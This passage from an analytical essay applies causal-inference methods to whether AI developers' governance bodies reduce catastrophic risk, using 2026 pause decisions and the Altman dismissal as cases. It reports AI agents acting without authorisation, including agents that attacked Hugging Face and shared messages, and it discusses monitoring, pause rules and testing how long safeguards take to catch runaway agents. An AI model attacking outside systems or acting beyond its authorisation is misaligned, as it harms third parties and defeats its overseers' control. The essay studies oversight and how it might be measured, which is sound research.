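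To see the size of the error, suppose a rating averages six equally weighted domains, one of which is governance. Two companies each score 50 out of 100 in the other five, but the company with a trust scores 90 in governance and the other scores 30. Their overall scores are 56.7 and 46.7. The ten-point gap comes entirely from governance and would be the same if the trust had never met.

The institute's two listed sources for Anthropic's trust are announcements by Anthropic, so the credit depends on what the company says the trust can do, not on evidence of what it has done. Stelling and colleagues' rating has a similar problem, because it scores board oversight, internal audit and executive responsibility for risk as part of governance. Anthropic received 75% for documenting a role like that of an executive risk officer, on a criterion where the median score was 0%.

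Removing the governance criteria and recalculating the scores would help but would not be enough. Many of the remaining points reward published policies and disclosures, and a trust or foundation could lead a company to write more of these without making its models safer. Expert reviewers who know that a company has a trust may also give it the benefit of the doubt on other questions. To avoid this, they would have to grade the evidence without knowing the companies' names or structures, which would be hard because the companies are so well known.

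A substitute outcome for testing governance should therefore measure how well safeguards work and give no credit for the arrangements that are supposed to improve them. One candidate is how long an agent's unauthorised activity continues before someone stops it. Outsiders could measure this by planting the same incidents at every developer at unannounced times. Every company would then face the same number of incidents, so none could look safer by reporting fewer. The measure is also plausibly connected to catastrophe, because an agent that operates unnoticed for a week can do more damage than one stopped after ten minutes. It would be of little use for a model that helps a user make a pathogen, so researchers would need a separate measure there, such as the time an expert takes to get past the released product's filters.

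## Why a difference between companies cannot simply be credited to governance

Suppose outsiders planted the same incidents at five developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI stopped the runaway agents in 30 minutes on average while Google, Meta and xAI took two hours. The guardian bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI might still have contributed little to the gap, since the five companies differ in many ways besides governance.

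### The outcome that nobody observes

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the time a developer would take to stop the agents if it had a guardian body, and Y(0) the time the same developer would take without one. The effect of a guardian body on that developer's stopping time is Y(1) − Y(0). A developer has only one structure at a time, so one of the two numbers is always missing. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes.

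The table fills in the missing numbers for five invented developers, with times in minutes.

| Developer | Guardian body? | Y(1) | Y(0) | Time a researcher observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| B | Yes | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | No | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| D | No | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| E | No | 120 | 130 | 130 |

A guardian body saves ten minutes at every developer in the table. But a researcher who sees only the last column would find an average of 30 minutes with a guardian body and 120 without, and might conclude that it saves 90. Writing Z = 1 for developers that have a guardian body and Z = 0 for the others, the observed difference splits into two parts:

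E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z=1] + (E[Y(0) | Z=1] − E[Y(0) | Z=0])

Here, −90 = −10 + (40 − 120). The −10 is the effect of the guardian bodies at A and B. The remaining −80 is the difference that would have existed between those companies and the others even without guardian bodies, and it comes from confounders. A researcher can remove it only if there is no unmeasured confounding, which *Causal Inference* (2025) explains to mean that among companies alike in every measured respect, it is as good as random which ones have a guardian body.

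### What else could explain a difference

Capability is one confounder, because an agent that can break into a network does more damage when it misbehaves than one that cannot. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, shows how such a factor can reverse a comparison. In a study of kidney stones, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall because 75% of the surgical patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 23% of the other patients. Similarly, a developer with a guardian body could have fewer incidents per run than one without, for both weak and strong models, but more per run overall because it mostly runs strong models.

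How customers use a model also affects how seriously it can fail. An agent with permission to run commands on a company's servers can do more damage than a chatbot that suggests recipes. Dividing incidents by hours of use doesn't correct for this difference, and outsiders usually lack the data to do so. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have released high-level, anonymised usage statistics, but that disclosure is limited overall.

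At Anthropic, the same people chose the governance structure and decided how cautious to be. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how a team left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the company as a public benefit corporation. It credits this legal form with making safety an obligation instead of a marketing story. That seems too generous, because the legal duty is hard to enforce and people who founded a company around safety would probably have run it cautiously under any charter. Anthropic's Y(0) was therefore probably low.

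Founders may also adopt a guardian body only where they expect it to work. The textbook simulates 500 patients and a treatment that makes them about half a unit less healthy on average but helps those who are already healthiest. When a doctor who knew whom the treatment would help gave it only to them, the treated patients ended up 2.17 units healthier than the rest. When the doctor tossed a coin instead, the treated patients ended up 0.55 units less healthy, close to the true average effect. A trust may likewise work best at a company that is already cautious. If so, even proof that Anthropic's trust reduces risk would not show that a law forcing Meta to create one would do the same.

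Skilled safety researchers can choose where to work, which complicates the comparison. Their skill is a confounder if they join Anthropic because they admire its founders, but part of the trust's effect if they join because of the trust. Many recruits would probably give both reasons. The effects of losing staff are just as hard to attribute. If OpenAI's safety record worsened because it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, someone simply comparing the companies would blame its governance structure, even if the Foundation had no part in the dismissals.

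A developer with large profits from another business can postpone a release more easily than one that must show investors rapid growth. Investor pressure may also lead a company to weaken both its guardian body and its safeguards, which would make the guardian body look more important than it was. Competition can change a developer's behaviour without changing its structure. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, so a developer could accept more risk once a rival had released a more dangerous model.

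Regulators also treat the companies differently. California's November 2026 lawsuit is against OpenAI alone, and Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice. If OpenAI contains its agents better next year, the lawsuit could be the reason, rather than the Foundation.

Finally, companies that look harder for incidents find more of them. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) describes the same problem in medicine. In one study, people who started taking statins, a cholesterol drug, seemed to develop diabetes more often, but part of the increase may have come from their seeing doctors more often and so being tested for it more. Núñez and Matthews rank outcomes by how much extra medical attention can distort them, from death by any cause, which it cannot distort, to complaints such as headaches. Attacks that an outside company notices,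 as Hugging Face did, are therefore a better basis for comparing developers than rules that agents quietly broke in internal tests.

These factors bias the comparison in different directions. The capable agents and frequent disclosures of Anthropic and OpenAI make guardian bodies look less effective than they are, while cautious founders and skilled staff make them look more effective. Without measuring each factor, nobody can tell whether a raw comparison overstates or understates the benefit of guardian bodies.

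### Adjusting for safety spending

A researcher might try to make the comparison fairer by including only companies that spend the same amount on safety. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) explains why this can fail. If a treatment works partly by changing another variable, called a mediator, holding that variable fixed blocks part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Safety spending is probably a mediator here, because a larger safety budget is one of the main things a guardian body could obtain.

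A hypothetical developer spends $100 million a year on safety and has 60 incidents. A guardian body gets it to spend $200 million, which prevents 20 incidents. The guardian body also stops risky releases, which prevents five more. The developer now has 35 incidents, so the guardian body has prevented 25. But if a researcher compared this developer with one that spends $200 million without a guardian body and has 40 incidents, the guardian body would get credit for preventing only five.

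The adjustment could even make the guardian body look harmful. A developer that spends $200 million without one must have another reason to, such as unusually cautious founders. If their caution also prevents ten incidents directly, the developer has 30 incidents and looks safer than the one with the guardian body. Cinelli and colleagues also describe this problem. If both the guardian body and the founders' unmeasured caution influence spending, holding spending fixed creates a false link between the two.

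Ignoring safety spending can also mislead, because cautious founders may have raised it before any guardian body existed. A better approach is to measure the founders' caution directly, or to adjust for what the company spent before it adopted its governance structure. But Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, so it has no earlier budget to adjust for, and its budget before it announced the trust in 2023 is a poor guide to what it would spend now without the trust. Counting safety staff instead of dollars would not solve the problem, since a bigger budget pays for more staff. Model capability can be a mediator as well as a confounder, because a guardian body might stop its company from building the most dangerous model it could.

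A researcher can legitimately adjust for a mediator such as the budget when asking whether a guardian body has any effect beyond raising it. That question is narrower than whether the guardian body makes the company safer.

### One company for each structure

The notation Y(1) assumes that any differences between guardian bodies do not affect the outcome. The statistics textbook uses weight loss to illustrate the problem. People can lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery, which may affect their lifespan differently, so "the effect of losing weight" is not well defined. Similarly, Anthropic's trust works through the directors it elects, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can block a release itself. Averaging the two companies' safety records would not show the effect of either arrangement.

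A researcher who studies the two arrangements separately has only one company for each, so anything else unusual about Anthropic could explain its record just as well as the trust does. For example, its results might be due to another part of its governance, such as its equivalent of an executive risk officer, rather than to the trustees.

### Companies that copy one another

Comparing companies also requires assuming "no interference", meaning that one company's structure does not affect another's outcomes. *Causal Inference* gives vaccination as an example where this assumption fails, because a person's chance of infection also depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. If five developers each have one of two possible structures, and each structure can affect every developer's outcome, each developer has 2⁵ = 32 potential outcomes instead of two.

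Developers influence one another. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have collaborated on alignment evaluations. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one developer commits to a safety measure, the others gain evidence that it is practical and a concrete example to copy.

When other companies copy a safeguard, comparing companies can hide most of the benefit of the guardian body that prompted it. Suppose five developers each have 80 incidents a year, and one developer's trust gets it to invent a safeguard that cuts its incidents to 40. The other four adopt a weaker version and fall to 60 each. The first developer then has only 20 fewer incidents a year than each of the others, but the trust has prevented 40 at its own company and 20 at each of the other four, or 120 in total.

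Competition can make a governance structure look more effective than it is. If a trust delays a release and its company falls from 80 incidents to 60, a rival that hurries to win its customers might rise from 80 to 100. The company with the trust would then have 40 fewer incidents than its rival, although the combined total would still be 160.

Companies probably copy each other's written policies more fully than they copy each other's practices. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers' safety frameworks often share elements, but it also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Copying may therefore affect ratings of documents more than it affects tests of safeguards.

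### How little five companies can prove

Even without confounders or copying, five companies would be too few to credit a difference to governance. If a lottery had decided which two of five developers received guardian bodies, a researcher could use a permutation test. The test assumes that guardian bodies make no difference to any developer, so each developer's result would have been the same whichever two had won. The researcher calculates the difference between winners and losers for each of the ten possible pairs of winners, then counts how many of these differences are at least as large as the observed one.

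The number of ways to choose G₁ developers out of G is

G! / (G₁! (G − G₁)!)

which is 10 for two out of five. In the clearest possible result, the two developers with guardian bodies have the two best records, so only the real pair produces a difference this large. The one-sided p-value is then 1 in 10. It cannot be lower, and researchers usually require less than 1 in 20.

| Developers | With a guardian body | Possible lottery results | Smallest one-sided p-value |
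|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 5% |
| 7 | 3 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 12 | 2 | 66 | 1.5% |

If three of seven developers have guardian bodies, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 35, or 2.9%, and it requires those three to rank first, second and third. If they rank first, second and fourth instead, and the researcher compares ranks, the p-value doubles to 5.7%. If Anthropic's trust has to be treated as a category of its own, the researcher is back to comparing one company with four others, and the p-value can't be lower than 20%.

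Recording more incidents would not lower these limits, because a guardian body covers a whole company. A thousand incidents at each of five developers would make the five results more precise but leave only ten possible pairs. Adding smaller developers would increase the number of pairs, but their models may be so much weaker that they make poor comparisons.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistics for grouped data, describes two versions of the p-value. One leaves out the real assignment, so the clearest possible result with five developers would have a p-value of 0 out of 9. A p-value of zero from five companies would be absurd, and the more common version avoids this by counting the real assignment. The guide also mentions permutation tests for small and varied groups, but these need at least four members on each side, or eight developers in total.

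According to the guide, permutation tests are not exact if nobody assigned the treatment at random or if the treated groups differ systematically from the rest. Both problems apply here. Founders and investors chose the structures, so even a p-value of 1 in 35 would show only that such a pattern would rarely arise by chance if the structures had been assigned at random, and the founders' caution could easily have produced the same pattern.

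### Designs that could do better

Studying one company before and after a change in its structure rules out the influence of anything that stayed fixed, such as who founded it. xAI dropped its benefit-corporation status in 2024, and Anthropic's founders gained their special share when the company listed in November 2026. The statistics textbook illustrates this design's weakness with someone whose headache goes away after an aspirin but might have gone away without it. The design assumes that the developer's risk would have stayed the same without the change, which is its assumption most likely to fail. The developer's models may have become more capable in the meantime. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes an industry-wide shift from voluntary principles towards specific requirements for testing and deployment, so a company might also have improved under its old structure.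 A stock market listing is an especially poor test because it brings new money and new disclosure duties along with the new share classes.

Audit laws that take effect at different times would let researchers compare changes in two groups of developers, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose incidents fall from 60 to 30 at developers that a new law covers and from 50 to 40 at those it does not. The law's estimated effect is a reduction of 20 incidents, the drop of 30 in the first group minus the 10 that would presumably have happened anyway. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is called "parallel trends". For AI, this assumption is the one most likely to fail, because the audit laws apply to the largest frontier developers, whose models may improve faster than the comparison group's.

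Researchers often check whether the groups moved in parallel before a law took effect, but this is weak evidence that they would have kept doing so without it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reports simulations based on papers in three leading economics journals. Differences in trend that the usual checks would catch only half the time often produced errors at least as large as the estimated effect. The paper recommends asking how large a violation would overturn the conclusion. If the two groups had never drifted apart by more than five incidents a year before the law, the estimated reduction of 20 would still point to some benefit unless the later drift was at least four times as large, ignoring random error. One much more capable model could cause a larger drift than that. The study would also measure the effect of compulsory audits, not of guardian bodies.

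Giving every developer's model an identical test removes differences in the tasks and in how hard each company looks for faults, but not differences in founders, money or staff. The assumption most likely to fail is that the test measures the same thing in every model. Ziosi and colleagues note that small differences in prompts and setup can change results considerably, and that a test may give a model less computing time or poorer tools than it would have in use. Some models may also recognise the test when others do not. Identical tests would improve the outcome measure in any of these designs, but they would not show what caused a difference between companies.

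A researcher can also look for hidden confounders by comparing companies on an outcome that a guardian body should not affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions: the treatment must not cause the control outcome, and the control outcome must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Ordinary service outages could serve as the control. If developers with guardian bodies also had fewer outages, good general management might explain both their outage and safety records.

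Outages would be a poor check on detection effort, however, because customers notice them immediately, while only good monitoring reveals some kinds of misbehaviour. Núñez and Matthews criticise a kidney-disease study for a similar mismatch. It used broken bones as the control for high blood potassium, which usually has no symptoms and shows up only in blood tests. They suggest instead measuring the main outcome during a period when the treatment could not yet have worked, as studies of COVID-19 vaccines did with the first two weeks after vaccination. For a developer, the equivalent would be the first weeks after a new guardian body took office, before it had met. A drop in incidents in those weeks would point to some other cause.

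The outage check assumes that guardian bodies do not affect outages. This is its assumption most likely to fail, since a trust that appointed better directors might improve management generally. *Negative controls* adds that two opposite biases can cancel out and make a distorted comparison look unbiased. With five developers, the check also has the same ten possible pairs as the main comparison, so it would miss all but the largest differences.

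Random assignment deals with confounders more directly. A regulator could assign auditors by lottery, as the researchers did in Gujarat, though nobody is likely to assign guardian bodies that way. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for regulators to keep a list of auditors and rotate them among developers. Unlike a trust, an auditor is easy to replace, so the regulator could draw lots repeatedly. If it randomly chose two of five developers for a stricter type of audit every six months, each draw would have 10 possible results and four draws would have 10⁴ = 10,000, so the smallest possible p-value would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000.

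To estimate how much the stricter audits helped, the researcher would have to assume that their effects did not last into the next period. This is very likely false, because a developer that fixes a fault in January will still benefit in July, so the estimate would probably be too small. A longer gap between draws would reduce the problem but slow the study.

A single developer could run a much larger experiment by randomly choosing which of its internal AI systems to audit. If 20% of unaudited systems have a serious incident within a year and an audit halves this to 10%, about 200 systems in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer could also randomise checks during an agent's work. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the effects of steps such as verification or screening when researchers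 introduce them at random during an agent's task. The method accounts for how a check's value depends on the situation and on what the agent does next. The paper reports that a relatively small set of these randomised runs is enough to estimate the effects of many different rules for when to intervene.

Such an experiment assumes that auditing one system leaves the others unchanged, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Engineers would copy useful fixes to unaudited systems, which would make the audit look less effective than it was. Agents can also affect one another, as OpenAI's did when they shared messages during the attack on Hugging Face. The developer could reduce this interference by assigning each team and all its systems to the same group, but would then have fewer independent units to compare.

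Random assignment within a company seems the most likely of these designs to produce a credible estimate soon, because one willing developer could do it without a new law or more competitors. But it would estimate the effect of an audit. To credit Anthropic's trust with that effect, a researcher would also need evidence that the trust led the company to audit systems it would not otherwise have audited.

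## Tracing whether a governance body changed a decision

To investigate whether a governance body caused a decision, such as one to audit more systems, researchers can use process tracing, a method that historians and political scientists use to explain single events. The researchers work out what they should find in documents and testimony if each possible explanation were true, and then look for it.

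### How process tracing works

Suppose a developer postpones a release. If its safety committee caused the delay, a researcher would expect to find that managers were planning an earlier date until the committee objected, whereas if the committee made no difference, they would have chosen the delay before telling the committee. The researcher would also have to consider other causes, such as a written policy that required the delay or staff who threatened to resign.

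Some evidence can rule out an explanation. If the committee learned of the problem only after managers had decided on the delay, it can hardly have ordered it. Researchers call this a "hoop test", because an explanation has to pass through the hoop to remain plausible. Passing proves little, since the committee may have known about the problem and done nothing. A "smoking gun" is evidence that strongly supports an explanation, such as minutes in which managers ask to release the model and the committee refuses. Such minutes would almost settle the matter, but their absence wouldn't rule out the committee's influence, since it could have caused the delay another way, for instance through a phone call.

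Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence is worth. If H is the explanation and E the evidence,

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher starts with a 30% belief that the committee caused the delay. Minutes would record a refusal in 50% of cases where the committee caused the delay and 1% of cases where it did not. Finding a recorded refusal raises the researcher's belief to 96%, while reading complete minutes and finding none lowers it to 18%. A press release is weaker evidence if companies credit the committee in 20% of releases when it caused the delay and 5% when it did not. If the researcher has only a press release that doesn't mention the committee, the belief falls only from 30% to 27%. Most of the public evidence on the decisions of 2026 is like that press release.

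### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The clearest case of a guardian body acting against management came on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a day-by-day account. The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who did not take part in the meeting. According to Brockman, the technology chief, Mira Murati, was the only manager who knew of the decision in advance.

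The board said that Altman had hindered its work by not being "consistently candid" with it. By the next day, sources had told reporters that the board wanted him back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 20 November Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. Altman returned two days later. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo sat on the new board, and neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat at first.

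The board passes the first test, because managers would not have dismissed Altman themselves. But its decision lasted only five days. The staff and Microsoft had no formal power over the nonprofit's board, but the staff could quit and Microsoft could hire them, which would have left the company the board controlled with few employees. A researcher who looked only at the legal documents would have predicted that the dismissal would stand.

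It is less certain that the dismissal was about safety. Fried and Reiter write that the reasons were apparently related in part to safety, while one of Fan and Nguyen's sources describes a clash between people who favoured commercial products and those who favoured the nonprofit mission. The board's public statement did not mention a dangerous model or an inadequate safeguard. To connect the dismissal with the risk of catastrophe, a researcher would need the directors' notes on what they thought Altman had concealed and what they expected a new chief executive to do differently.

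### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic had pledged in its main safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for improving safety and on periodic risk reports.

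According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks, so this decision clearly called for their attention. Since the company adopted the new policy, the trustees either accepted it or failed to prevent it, but neither would show that they were useless. They may have been persuaded that a pause by Anthropic alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. They may also have obtained the risk reports in return for giving up the pledge, although that is speculation. Successive drafts of the policy would help settle whether the trustees changed it, if the drafts showed which promises were added after the trustees commented.

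A unanimous board vote would not show that every director agreed with the change, because some could have voted for it only because they thought they couldn't stop it.

Outsiders also had trouble establishing what powers the trust had. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, said the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. NDTV Profit instead found a power that works through the choice of directors in Anthropic's registration statement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that the agreement governing the trust was not public. An auditor would need that agreement to judge whether the trustees had declined to use a power or had never had it.

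### The slowdowns of August and September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, three developers slowed or stopped some of their work within about ten weeks.

| When | Developer | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the July attack | OpenAI | Runs of frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
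| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks |
| Disclosed by 15 September | Meta | The release of a Muse model |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

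Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior management approves or rejects its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that the committee could ask for delays until the company had met certain conditions. Kolter would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

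The framework itself seems to explain much of the slowdown in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. The framework requires adequate safeguards while a model at that level is being developed, even if the company never plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) accordingly described the slowdown as required. OpenAI might have had to do the same thing with a different committee, or with none. But managers can ignore or rewrite their own policy more easily if nobody is watching, and OpenAI was already planning to rewrite the framework.

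The two-week training pause was more of a choice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to attack and strengthen its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. The company estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. Because the pause came with changes to safeguards, it is evidence for the second link in the chain from structure to catastrophe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning.

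These three OpenAI posts attribute the decisions to "we" and do not mention the Safety and Security Committee. By the calculation above, that omission is weak evidence that the committee was passive. Сизов adds that, as of 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer a request for Kolter's view of the company's approach.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better documented. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says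 the company chose not to release the model. The difference matters because a developer gives up more by cancelling a model than by postponing it. The committee has the final say on releases, but its role in this decision is not public. It could have refused the model, approved a recommendation from Jain's team, or never received a request to release it.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Just over two weeks later, the company described the pauses in the table in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The two statements are compatible because the pauses covered certain kinds of training and testing, not whole models. It is not publicly known who proposed the pauses or whether the trust contributed to the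 decision.

The trust and the board also had vacancies. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and by October two of the trust's five places were open, according to Kahn. loops counted six directors in early October, three elected by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. If the board seat was already empty in August, the trust's directors lacked the majority that Anthropic's structure gave them on paper, and they would have needed a fourth director to force a pause that Amodei opposed.

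Meta is a useful contrast because it has no guardian body. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Zuckerberg dominates Meta's shareholder votes, so he could have approved the delay with little resistance. The public does not have the evidence that persuaded him, the original release date or any account of what Meta changed in the meantime.

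### Similar decisions under different structures

Governance structure may have mattered little in these events. A company controlled by its founder, a company under a trust and a company under a foundation all slowed down in the same season, and they shared strong reasons to do so. Axios reported that every major AI laboratory had disclosed recent cyber incidents, and that all the frontier companies had signed a public letter on pacing the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious accident just before a listing could have cost them a great deal. A profit-seeking board might well have ordered the same pauses.

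The two companies with guardian bodies responded differently, which supports this reading. In mid-August, OpenAI was pausing training while Anthropic was explaining why it did not have to, so having a guardian body evidently did not determine the response.

Alternatively, structure may have affected when the companies acted or how far they went. OpenAI repeatedly stopped training runs, which is a bigger sacrifice for a developer than holding back a finished product, and its foundation has the strongest formal powers of any guardian body in the industry. A strong guardian could explain why OpenAI went further than the others, but so could the fact that it had the worst incidents to deal with. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it had a model that it thought might be at the Critical level.

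The first reading seems somewhat more likely on the public evidence, because shared pressure explains why Meta acted and the policy on Critical models explains much of what OpenAI did. But that evidence is about whether the companies slowed down, and the guardians may have influenced the details. For example, OpenAI's managers might have proposed a one-week pause and the committee might have insisted on two. Outsiders comparing OpenAI with Meta would then have seen both companies slow down, as they would have if the committee had never met.

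In several of these cases, the influence of staff is better documented than that of guardians. Staff reversed the board's decision in 2023 and raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Staff pressure can therefore push a company towards caution or away from it, depending on what employees want.

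Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, called the August pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. But someone measuring the effect of governance needs to know whether the developer chose to pause or had to. A guardian body adds nothing to a pause that managers would have chosen anyway, but it may lead them to pause next time, when the incidents are less embarrassing and a rival is about to release a better model.

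### Whether guardians backfire

In discussing "Ben & Jerry's risk," Fried and Reiter argue that guardians who answer to nobody can harm investors and defeat their own mission. At Ben & Jerry's, the dispute over sales in Israel cost Unilever billions in market value, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, so the guardians can no longer put pressure on it. Fried and Reiter also point out that Murati and Ilya Sutskever, reportedly among the people at OpenAI most concerned with safety, eventually left and started competing AI companies.

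By their count, only three companies have ever had guardians of this kind, and two ended in a fiasco. That is compatible with a true fiasco rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Counting companies also hides most of what guardians do. For about two decades before their famous conflict, Ben & Jerry's independent directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private, and the directors may have won many of them. A researcher who traces only public disputes will find mostly failures, because guardians who persuade managers in private don't make the news.

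The evidence that Altman's dismissal made OpenAI less safe is also weak. People leave companies for many reasons, and a safety-minded researcher who starts a rival still cares about safety. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in the year after the crisis, and Altman left the committee a few months later. If the crisis led to those changes, it may have strengthened oversight in the long run, though no document establishes that it did.

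Fried and Reiter expect future companies to copy Anthropic's "kill switch", which lets investors remove guardians and so deters them from doing too much. The threat of removal also deters useful resistance. A trustee who wanted to stop a profitable but dangerous release would have to consider whether the trust would survive the attempt.

The case for guardian bodies depends on situations where managers are wrong and an ordinary board has a financial reason to agree with them. Anthropic (2026) describes its trustees as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and says they hold no equity in the company. California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. OpenAI promised that safety decisions would come before financial ones, and Kolter gained the right to observe all meetings of the for-profit board. Christiano thinks neither OpenAI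 nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he joined the committee because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly. Nathan Calvin, a persistent critic, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, but that they could also turn out to be only words and nobody yet knew which it would be.

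Independence alone may not be enough. According to Board Agenda, Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, argued after the 2023 crisis that directors also need incentives to pursue a social goal and possibly outside scrutiny of their decisions. He wanted boards to have "cognitive distance" from the people who build AI, and thought the board that fired Altman may have had too many AI experts. On that view, it is an advantage that Anthropic's trustees include an economist and a global health specialist. thezvi saw their lack of technical background as a weakness. Tallarita also concluded that no company structure can replace public regulation of catastrophic risk. Fan and Nguyen would strengthen those structures by legally requiring every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board.

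### Culture and rules

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026, after three and a half years at the company. In an essay that thezvi quotes at length, he wrote that companies need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He thinks discussion of specific rules and new laws misses this deeper need. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

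Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said the core of this criticism is correct. thezvi agrees that culture is important but wants rules and laws as well. He considers Anthropic's culture stronger than its rivals', but found staff there who expected to get by without a clear plan because they were better at running things.

Under OpenAI's new alert procedure, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Fortune (2026) reports that they must pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule gives ordinary employees the authority to stop very expensive work. Whether a researcher would use that authority on a run that a senior colleague has spent months preparing depends on how the last person who used it was treated.

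Robinson's own framework is the best evidence against placing culture far above rules. It defined Critical ability before anyone had built a model that met the definition, and OpenAI slowed Astra within a day of concluding that the model might meet it. A company with a good culture but no threshold could have argued for weeks about whether the results were alarming enough. Still, someone had to run the tests and report the result honestly, which no rule can guarantee.

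Company culture also complicates process tracing. If staff report problems early and managers act on them, the guardian body will have little to veto and so will leave few traces.

### The records an auditor would need

An auditor with access to the right documents could resolve much of this uncertainty. The table shows what each record would contain depending on whether a guardian body had changed a decision.

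| Record | If the body changed the decision | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Management's plans from before the body was consulted | An earlier release date or a shorter pause than the final one | The same dates as the final decision |
| Dated minutes and messages | The body asks for a delay before managers propose one | Managers report a delay they have already chosen |
| Dissents and abstentions | A director objects and the terms change | A director objects and the terms stay the same |
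| Vetoes and conditions | Managers meet the conditions before going ahead | Managers go ahead and meet them later or never |
| Safety Advisory Group recommendations that managers rejected | The committee reopens some of them | Every rejection stands |
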